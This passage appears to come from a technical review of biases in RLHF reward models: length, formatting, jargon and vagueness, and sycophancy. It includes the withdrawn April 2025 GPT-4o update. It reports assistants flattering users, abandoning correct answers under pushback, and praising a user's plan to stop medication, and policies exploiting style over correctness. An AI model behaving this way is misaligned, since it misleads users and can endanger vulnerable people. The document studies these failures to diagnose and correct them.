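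Random pairing roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT and reduced it on the other two datasets, with no loss of accuracy. This improvement did not carry over reliably to the policies. Their answers were shorter than the ordinary policy's on WebGPT, about the same length on Stack and longer on RLCD, and their win rates against it ranged from 44% to 58%.

Answers also grew longer when Singhal and colleagues trained policies with DPO, which uses no separate reward model. The average length rose to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD.

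### Separate heads for length and quality

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, kept all the preference pairs and gave the reward model's final layer two outputs, or heads, which share the rest of the network:

total score = quality score + length score

Training fits the total score to the preference pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. An extra term penalizes correlation between the quality score and token count, and encourages it between the length score and token count. Another term pushes the two heads to use different directions in the network's internal representation. The length head thus captures the part of people's choices that length can predict. The researchers then discard that head and train the policy on the quality score alone.

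They tested this on reward models built from the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna, using OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. Kendall's τ between score and length, which measures how closely the two rankings agree, fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

Those averages combine two very different results. An ordinary reward model agreed with people 86.8% of the time when they had preferred the longer answer and 39.3% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. The quality head narrowed that gap to 82.4% and 45.4%, but the second figure is still worse than guessing. Some of the remaining gap may be legitimate, since longer answers often contain more of what people want. It may also arise because the method measures correlation with length across a batch of answers to many prompts. A reward model can have no such correlation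 across a batch and still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

Chen and colleagues compared the policies at similar average lengths, so that a judge's preference for long answers could not easily distort the result. GPT-4 judged answers to 300 prompts, and the policies trained on the quality head did better than the others at every average length above 210 tokens. The comparison somewhat favoured the ordinary reward model, because its policies also used length penalties and limits on the reward, and received more tuning. Eight college students also preferred the quality-head policies at each of the three lengths tested, though each comparison used only 60 prompts.

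### When people want the longer answer

All these methods treat length as a nuisance, but a person who asks for a detailed explanation may be right to prefer the longer one. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the right influence of length depends on the question, and that removing it everywhere makes a reward model worse. They compared an ordinary reward model with balancing and ODIN on WebGPT, and added a method of their own. It has a third head that reads only the prompt and decides how much the length score should count:

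total score = quality score + weight for this prompt × length score

The table gives overall accuracy, then the share of pairs in which each reward model disagreed with people.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when people chose the longer answer | Errors when people chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19% | 64% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44% | 37% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45% | 39% |
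| Weight set by the prompt | 63.2% | 30% | 47% |

Bu and colleagues call the pairs in the third column "length-sensitive" and read the rise from 19% to about 45% as overcorrection. This reading is partly circular because they classified a pair as length-sensitive whenever the chosen answer was longer, without checking whether the question called for detail. A model that always picked the longer answer would make no errors on these pairs, so any method that weakens a preference for length will tend to make more. The drop in overall accuracy is better evidence for their argument. That drop was much larger here than in Chen and colleagues' own test of ODIN on a different dataset.

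A more independent check used questions from four Reddit forums, on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. Bu and colleagues lengthened one answer in each pair and shortened the other, then did the reverse, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. They also calculated how strongly people's ratings correlated with length in each forum. The ordinary reward model depended heavily on length in all four forums and ODIN depended on it less, while the model with a weight for each prompt matched the differences between forums more closely. This supports the idea that people's preference for length varies with the subject, though four forums are a small sample.

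Bu and colleagues also trained a policy on each reward model and had GPT-4o compare the answers. Answers averaged 198 tokens from the starting model and 261 from the policy trained on the ordinary reward model. The policy trained with balancing averaged 125 tokens and lost to the ordinary policy 45% to 25%, with the rest ties. ODIN's policy averaged 206 tokens and roughly matched the ordinary one, losing 31% to 28%. The policy trained with the prompt-dependent weight averaged 228 tokens and won 37% to 28%. Unlike Chen and colleagues, Bu and colleagues did not match the policies for length, so any bias toward longer answers in GPT-4o's judgments could have helped their policy against balancing and ODIN. It would not explain the win over the ordinary policy, whose answers were longer. The new reward model's gain in accuracy did not hold with two other base models, where it was slightly less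 accurate than the ordinary one but still more accurate than balancing and ODIN.

### Length in current reward models

Developers have since built training sets meant to remove the preference for long answers, and some reward models now tend to prefer shorter ones. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Four were close to the top of RewardBench 2, a common test of reward models, and the fifth was a DeBERTa-based model from 2023. For each grade-school maths problem in a set, the researchers had Llama 3.1 write a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a more verbose version of the correct answer. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the concise correct ones 171 and the verbose ones 477. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise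 or verbose.

None of the five did. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but usually preferred the correct answer when it was verbose. Several of the newer models picked the correct answer less often when it was verbose. These models sometimes gave a higher score to a shorter answer that was wrong, which is an error even if some readers would rather not have 477 words on a school maths problem. Such errors are easy to detect in maths, but Fein and colleagues point out that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended writing.

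On RewardBench 2, however, scores still rose with length. The correlation was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Fein and colleagues say had overcorrected. The results are compatible because the benchmark correlation pools answers to different prompts. As explained in the first section, a reward model can add any constant to all the scores for one prompt without changing its loss. If prompts that call for long answers happen to get higher scores, the pooled correlation will be positive even if the model doesn't score the longer of two answers to the same prompt higher. Only score differences between answers to the same prompt affect what the policy learns to write.

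Among answers to the same prompt, the effect was much smaller. Fein and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of 512 general prompts, and the absolute correlation between score and length averaged 0.10 across the five models. Singhal and colleagues had found averages between 0.55 and 0.72 in 2023. The gap is large, but the studies used different prompts and different models to write the answers, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

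The difference between pooled and within-prompt correlations also matters for repairs. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) proposed correcting a finished reward model's scores, without retraining, by estimating how scores change with length across a collection of answers and subtracting that trend. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the same five reward models. On general prompts, the average pooled correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, however, all four newer models ended up favouring shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger correlation with length than before. The subtracted trend came partly from differences between prompts, so it was too steep for answers to the same prompt.

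Fein and colleagues' own correction removes a direction in the reward model's activations that separates verbose from concise answers. It reduced the average within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04. This comparison is not fully independent because the two 2026 papers share three authors, who all helped devise the correction. Lamparth and colleagues also report that other biases can grow when developers correct for length.

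Other recent fixes try to describe the effect of length more accurately. Zhao, Cai and colleagues, in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fit a curve to the relation between length and reward, because earlier methods often assumed a straight line. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* adds training pairs with similar content but different lengths, and pairs with similar length but different content. It reports that policies trained on the resulting reward model write more concise answers.

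## Style: scoring two versions of the same answer

Singhal and colleagues' length bands could not show whether reward models were scoring the extra words or the extra information in them. Any correlation between a feature and a score has the same problem, because features of writing tend to occur together. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a collection of texts in which the most negative ones also have the most typos. If a reward model gives the negative texts lower scores on average, it may be penalizing negativity, typos or both.

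Researchers can get round this with counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature. If the score changes when only the feature changes, the feature caused the change. Averaging over many pairs gives the size of the effect:

effect = average of (score with the feature − score without it)

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. One answer says in a plain sentence to boil it for about ten minutes, then put it in cold water. The other has a bold heading and three bullet points, which say that timing depends on several factors, technique matters and tastes differ, but it gives no cooking time. A reward model scores the plain answer 1.2 and the formatted one 2.0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap of 0.8 implies a 69% chance that a person would prefer the formatted answer.

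Those two scores don't reveal whether the formatting or the vagueness earned the extra 0.8 points. Finding out takes two more versions, one formatted and specific, the other plain and vague. Here are scores from two imaginary reward models that agree on the original pair:

| Version | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and specific | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Formatted and specific | 2.4 | 1.3 |
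| Plain and vague | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Formatted and vague | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The first reward model adds 1.2 points for formatting and subtracts 0.4 for vagueness. The second adds 0.1 for formatting and 0.7 for vagueness. Both total 0.8 points, so a developer who saw only the scores for the original pair could easily try to correct the wrong bias.

### Rewriting an answer twice

When there are thousands of answers, researchers use a language model to write the missing versions. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change one feature of each text and nothing else, but it often made other changes and nearly always corrected typos. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore measures the effect of correcting typos as well as the effect of the feature.

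To fix this, they had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to restore the original feature, then compared the two rewritten versions. Both have corrected spelling, so the effect of the correction cancels out.

To test the method, they measured the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should not change the score, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review began with "It" and scored −7.6. Its first rewrite began with "Great" and scored −5.6, and its second began with "It" again and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites shows no effect. Across all the reviews, estimates from simple averages and single rewrites moved further from zero as the share of misspelled words grew, but estimates from double rewriting stayed close to zero.

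The proof that the errors cancel assumes that GPT-4o's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature. If GPT-4o cut detail whenever it added bullet points but didn't restore any when it removed them, the comparison would still mix formatting with detail. There is also no objective test of whether a rewrite changed the intended feature, so researchers have to read samples and judge.

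Double rewriting gave much smaller effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than simple averages did on several leading reward models of the time. NCSOFT, a South Korean games company, had built one of these models to correct several biases in another, including length bias. Measured by double rewriting, NCSOFT's model had improved less than it seemed to, and it may have begun to penalize complexity.

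Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement, but this applies only to length with everything else held fixed. During policy training, other features change along with length. If longer answers score well because they contain more detail, training will still push the policy to write longer answers. Reber and colleagues did not train any policies, and they say it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature carries over to a policy trained on that model's scores.

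### Lists, jargon and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses double rewriting to compare how reward models and people judge five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. In one example, a plain answer about exercise mentions healthy blood pressure, and the jargon version says "hemodynamic homeostasis" instead. A vague answer touches on many aspects of a topic without explaining any of them.

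GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to increase the feature, and then rewrote that version to reduce it. The two rewrites formed the pair. Each feature had 100 questions, and those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing, because a vague answer to a scientific question is clearly worse.

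Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared these verdicts with the choices of four reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection of preference pairs.

The reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. They scored the version with jargon higher 47.5% of the time, slightly under half, but people chose it only 20.9% of the time. The vague version scored higher about 61% of the time, also far more often than people chose it. The structured version scored higher 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. People chose the sycophantic version roughly half the time, and the reward models scored it higher slightly less often than that.

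A reward model and human judges can choose a style equally often but still disagree on individual pairs, so the researchers also counted how often the model's choice differed from the human majority's. The average was 39.4%, ranging from 12.6% for structure to more than half for jargon and vagueness. Two judges who independently chose the jargon-heavy answer 47.5% and 20.9% of the time would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models were no better than chance at picking out the few jargon-heavy answers that people liked.

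The human verdicts are themselves unreliable for some features. The published agreement rates imply that all three judges agreed on only 14 of the 89 length pairs that had a clear majority, compared with 56 of 98 for vagueness. However, the vagueness pairs needed expert judges, and three of the researchers judged them, knowing what the study was about.

Some of these reward models' apparent preference for vague answers may really be a preference for structured ones, which they strongly favoured. In a pair printed in the appendix, the vague answer is a series of labelled points, while the specific one is continuous prose. Double rewriting would not separate the two preferences if GPT-4o adds labels only when it makes an answer vaguer.

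Language models used as judges were biased in the same direction. The preferences of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed most from people's on length and vagueness. Unlike the reward models, they also chose the sycophantic version roughly 75–85% of the time.

To look for a cause, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one of the two answers had a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. The skew for jargon is small, but WebGPT's skew towards longer answers was also small, and the reward models trained on WebGPT learned little besides a preference for length.

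Skewed labels are a less convincing explanation for the reward models' preference for length. Length had about the same correlation with the labels in the training sample as in the rewritten pairs, where people usually preferred the shorter version but the reward models still favoured the longer one. In the rewritten pairs, the average correlation across all five features between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models.

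### Retraining on rewritten answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the biases by fine-tuning the reward models on altered preference pairs. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs for each feature, and for structure and jargon they also mixed in some ordinary examples.

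The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose the version with more of it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
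| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Disagreement fell by clearly more than sampling error only for vagueness and jargon. Every new pair puts the feature in the losing answer, so the reward model learns to penalize it. That is useful when the model favors the feature more than people do. It did not favor structure or sycophancy more than people do, and disagreement on those two seems to have risen slightly.

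Training on length, jargon and vagueness together also lowered the rate for jargon to just over 23%, close to people's 20.9%, and the rate for length to 45.2%, still well above people's 33.7%. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, dropped by about 0.9% on average. However, GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test versions from similar instructions, so the reward models may partly have learned to detect GPT-4o's way of being vague or technical. The study did not train a policy using the retrained reward models.

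### When the wrong answer has the better formatting

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on pairs of answers in which the wrong answer can have the more appealing style. It has about 1,300 prompts in chat, maths, code and safety, each with a right and a wrong answer. Outside the safety prompts, GPT-4o wrote both, so a reward model can't succeed just by recognising the stronger writer. The errors can be small. For example, one wrong answer about Schrödinger's cat uses "entanglement" instead of "superposition". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the right answer 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66.

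Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing every style of the right answer with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. Liu and colleagues call three of them easy because the right answer has the more elaborate style, three normal because the styles match, and three hard because the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

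In the egg example, the first reward model's preference for the specific answer depends on which answer is formatted. If the specific answer is formatted and the vague one is plain, they score 2.4 and 0.8, and the implied preference for the specific answer is 83%. It falls to 60% when the styles match and to 31% when only the vague answer is formatted, so in that last case the reward model wrongly scores the vague answer higher.

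Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. These four were among the 20 with the highest overall accuracy:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 88.4% | 66.5% | 33.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Guessing would give 50% in every column. Skywork-Reward had the best overall average and found the right answer about three times in four when styles matched. Since it could usually tell right from wrong, a hard score below 50% means that style often outweighed correctness. The effect was worst in maths and code, where its hard scores were 28.4% and 30.7%. SOLAR, a language model trained with DPO and scored by its implicit reward, showed the opposite pattern and did best when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one.

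The hard setting tests more than formatting. The concise answers are summaries, and in chat they average 40 tokens, compared with roughly 400 for the detailed wrong answers. A detailed answer with one mistake may contain much correct information that the summary lacks, and some readers might reasonably prefer it. That reason for preferring the detailed answer is much weaker when the answer is a maths solution with the wrong result.

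It is uncertain whether the test predicts how a policy will behave. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the policies trained on them, and found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the policies' results on maths, code and safety tasks. The p-value was 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold for significance. For RewardBench, the correlation was only 0.21.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) retested six reward models from 2024 and 2025 before trying to correct their formatting bias by changing the models' internals. Hard scores ranged from 33.9% to 53.7%. Two of the newer models, both from the team behind RewardBench 2, still had the problem, scoring 43.8% and 51.0%. Politeness could also mislead a reward model. In a separate test, the researchers added small marks of politeness to the rejected answers, and Skywork-Reward's accuracy fell from 65.5% to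 61.0%.

Researchers still use RM-Bench to test fixes for reward models, as in *Patterning in Practice* (2026). *BiasReducer* (2026) combines RM-Bench's hard setting with a new test built from Chatbot Arena votes in which people rejected the longer or more heavily formatted answer. The new test guards against the objection that readers might have wanted the extra detail.

### Changing the wording of both answers

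RM-Bench gives one answer a stylistic advantage over the other. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) mostly makes the same kind of change to both answers, so the better one should stay better. It applies 28 transformations to the pairs in RewardBench. Some paraphrase the text or translate it into Spanish and back. Others add typos, put spaces around punctuation or wrap the text in quotation marks. A few are adversarial, such as one that adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the wrong one.

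The researchers tested seven scalar reward models and three that generate a verdict as text. Both kinds lost accuracy, often falling below 50% under the more adversarial transformations. The scalar model that was most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations, so the RewardBench ranking is a poor guide to which model will stay accurate under such transformations.

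One transformation exposed a flaw in RewardBench's maths pairs. The correct answer always puts the result in a box, and the wrong answer always puts it under the heading "# Answer", so a reward model could get every pair right by choosing the boxed answer. Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from over 95% to as little as 73%. Even 73% is well above chance, so these reward models were not relying on the box alone. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, the formatting difference favours reward models trained on preference data that GPT-4 generated.

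Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. Their training data had numerical ratings, so the loss for each answer was

loss = (score − human rating)² + α × (score − score of the paraphrase)²

The first term fits the rating, and the second penalizes any change in score when only the wording changes. The coefficient α, set to 10, weights the second term.

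| Type of prompt | Ordinary model, original pairs | Ordinary model, transformed pairs | Paraphrase-trained model, original pairs | Paraphrase-trained model, transformed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Maths and code | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The new reward model lost some accuracy on the original pairs but did better on transformed ones, except on safety prompts, which its training data did not specifically cover. On chat prompts, the average accuracy loss from transformations other than paraphrasing fell from 15.9 points to 8.3. Paraphrasing was one of the milder changes there, lowering the ordinary model's accuracy by only 5.0 points, so most of the brittleness in these tests came from typos, stray symbols and distracting text. Llama 3 wrote the paraphrases,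 and the researchers checked only a small sample to see whether they kept the original meaning.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used reWordBench to compare other training methods. Wu and colleagues also used their reward model to pick the best of 64 answers from a language model. Its picks beat the ordinary reward model's in up to 59% of comparisons, and the advantage was smaller when they fine-tuned a policy on such picks. Win rates were still 52% to 58% among answers of nearly equal length. But the judge was the same Llama 3 model that had written the paraphrases, so its own preferences in wording may have raised these rates.

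## Agreement with the user: from preference labels to a withdrawn ChatGPT update

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is harder to classify as a reward model error than a penalty for stray punctuation, because people often like answers that agree with them.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, traced sycophancy from preference labels to trained policies. They first measured it in five assistants, including Claude 2 and GPT-4, and named several kinds. In feedback sycophancy, the assistant is kinder about an argument or a poem when the user claims to have written it. In answer sycophancy, it moves its answer towards a belief the user has mentioned. Suggesting a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27%, even when the user added "but I'm really not sure". In mimicry sycophancy, the assistant repeats a user's mistake.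 One assistant could name John Donne as the author of a poem, but discussed it as Sylvia Plath's when the user attributed it to her.

Assistants also backed down when users challenged them. When told "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. GPT-4, the most resistant of the five assistants, did so on 42%.

### What predicted people's choices

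To find out whether the labels encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature counted as 1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were level. A regression then gave every feature a weight:

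P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the score gap written as a sum of readable parts. It predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

With everything else equal, no single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, but an authoritative tone was sometimes the strongest when the researchers left out some of the data or one of the other features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

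The six-point difference is about the size of WebGPT's lean towards longer answers, and an optimal policy under a weak KL penalty would turn even a lean that small into near-certainty. However, the regression shows only a correlation, and it relies on GPT-4's judgement of what each answer contained. It also pools users who were right with users who were wrong.

### A persuasive falsehood against a correction

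Sharma and colleagues therefore built a test in which the user is always wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each one being true. "Climate change is a hoax" was among the easiest, and "the sun is yellow when viewed from space" was among the hardest. For each misconception, a language model generated 4,096 paragraphs arguing for it, and the researchers selected the one that a reward model scored highest.

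The reward model used to train Claude 2 then scored these paragraphs against two kinds of correction. It scored the false paragraph above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the false paragraph, but on the hardest misconceptions the false paragraph scored higher 45% of the time.

A preference for length or detail, rather than sycophancy, could explain much of the 95% figure, because it comes from comparing a polished paragraph with a single short sentence. The 45% figure comes from comparing two paragraphs, although the false one had an advantage because it was the best of 4,096 attempts.

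Five crowdworkers also judged each pair in the second kind of comparison, without being able to look anything up. They generally preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them was the user who had stated the belief, so their wrong choices show that a good argument for a falsehood can persuade a stranger, but not how people choose when an answer flatters them.

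### Some kinds of sycophancy fell

Stronger optimisation against a reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy, although it should produce more agreement if the reward model favours agreement. Sharma and colleagues drew up to 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best. Answer sycophancy and mimicry sycophancy fell as the number of answers grew.

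During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, feedback and mimicry sycophancy increased, but the researchers report no such rise in answer sycophancy. With an older 52-billion-parameter assistant and a different reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy increased, while mimicry showed no clear trend. These results are compatible with a reward model that rewards both truth and agreement, with the outcome depending on the prompts, the starting policy and the optimisation method. The policies were also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

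In a further experiment, the researchers began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for honesty and the assistant agrees to provide it. With this addition, the same reward model consistently selected less sycophantic answers, which suggests that it could already detect some of the falsehoods it otherwise rewarded.

When every candidate answer came from a policy instructed to deceive, the ordinary reward model did much worse than a perfect judge, which would pick a truthful answer whenever one existed. On the hardest misconceptions, choosing the best of 4,096 answers with the reward model still gave a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for the perfect judge.

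### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Within days, users were sharing examples of its extravagant praise. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) reports that one Reddit user told ChatGPT he was going to stop taking his medication, and that the reply began "I am so proud of you". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*.

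By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Flattery was part of the reason. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

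OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

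A signal can lose influence in this way without changing at all. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 2.0 and a flattering one 1.0, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 1.3. If w is the weight on user ratings, the candid answer's lead is

(1 − w) × 1.0 − w × 0.8

The candid answer leads by 1.0 when w is 0 and by 0.1 when w is 0.5. When w is 0.6, the flattering answer leads by 0.08, even though neither signal's scores have changed. These numbers are hypothetical because OpenAI has not published its weights.

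OpenAI's explanation goes beyond what it observed. Its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. A small group of users tried the new version in a live comparison and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mainly about tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, so it had to weigh favourable results against a few testers' unease, and it released the update based on the results.

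OpenAI inferred these causes and calls its diagnosis an "early assessment". It did not publish a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal, or the rate of sycophancy before and after the update. It says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, saying that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

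The incident is therefore good evidence that a model can pass the usual tests and please its first users, yet be so sycophantic that its developer withdraws it. It is much weaker evidence that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were the main cause. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy as part of its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user comparisons look good.

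### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when optimisation should increase sycophancy. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let p be the share of agreeing answers under the starting policy. Write M_agree for the average of e^(score/λ), the optimal policy's multiplier, among agreeing answers and M_correct for its average among corrections. The new share of agreeing answers is

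p × M_agree / (p × M_agree + (1 − p) × M_correct)

The share rises if M_agree is larger than M_correct and falls if it is smaller. When λ is large, so that the policy can't move far, the result depends on which group has the higher average score. When λ is small, a few very high scores can outweigh the average.

This example is adapted from one of theirs. The starting policy agrees half the time, and corrections always score 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, but the tenth scores 5, perhaps because it is beautifully written. Agreeing answers therefore average only 0.5, so the reward model looks safe. With λ at 10, which trains the policy only lightly, the share of agreeing answers falls from 50% to 49.1%. With λ at 1, it rises to 85.3%. A developer who checked only average scores, or only a lightly trained policy, would wrongly expect more training to reduce agreement.

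Shapira and colleagues add that amplification nearly disappears when the starting policy puts high probability on the correct answer, because there is little agreement to amplify. This holds only when differences in reward are moderate, because a large enough difference can make even a rare answer dominant.

They then trace the scores back to the labels. Only pairs with one agreeing answer and one correction can reveal a preference between the two groups. If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the data is unlimited, then

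average score gap = average of ln(P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correction wins))

where the average on the right runs over all such mixed pairs. Agreement can win most comparisons and still get a lower average score. Suppose an agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth pair it is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. The average on the right is about −0.09, so corrections score higher on average.

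Annotators may lean towards agreement because they find a supportive answer more pleasant or because they hold the same false belief as the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, and that independent judges would produce less sycophantic reward models. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings are an extreme case because the user who holds the belief also rates the answer.

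They did test existing reward models for a bias towards agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, and had a language model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts and favoured the corrections on most. The researchers then applied best-of-N selection to answers from another model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell on the others.

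This experiment confirms only part of the theory. Some of the result was expected, because selecting the answers a reward model scores highly will produce more of whatever it scores highly. The more useful finding is that a bias in the scores, measured on answers one model was instructed to write, also predicted what happened with another model's ordinary answers. The experiment did not test the step from human labels to scores, which has only been proved under ideal conditions.

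### A penalty for agreement

The theory leads to a correction. Whenever the user's belief is false, subtract a fixed amount from the score of every agreeing answer:

penalty = λ × ln(M_agree / M_correct)

If the formula gives a negative number, the penalty is zero. In the example with λ at 1, the penalty is 1.76 points and lowers the share of agreeing answers from 85.3% back to 50%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies no more sycophantic than the starting one, the policy trained with this penalty is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy. The penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities of any two corrections or of any two agreeing answers.

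But the policy started at 50%, and the penalty doesn't reduce sycophancy that existed before RLHF. It also requires a program that detects both a false belief and an answer that endorses it, even by omission. A policy trained against such a program could learn to exploit its mistakes. Since calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, the researchers propose one shared penalty, which prevents an increase in sycophancy only on average. They haven't trained a policy with either version, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

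### Copied error or invented shortcut

A reward model can come to reward false agreement in two ways. Annotators may have preferred the false answers, in which case the model reproduces their preference accurately. Or annotators may have preferred agreement when the user was right, and the model learned to reward agreement itself, even where they would have wanted a correction.

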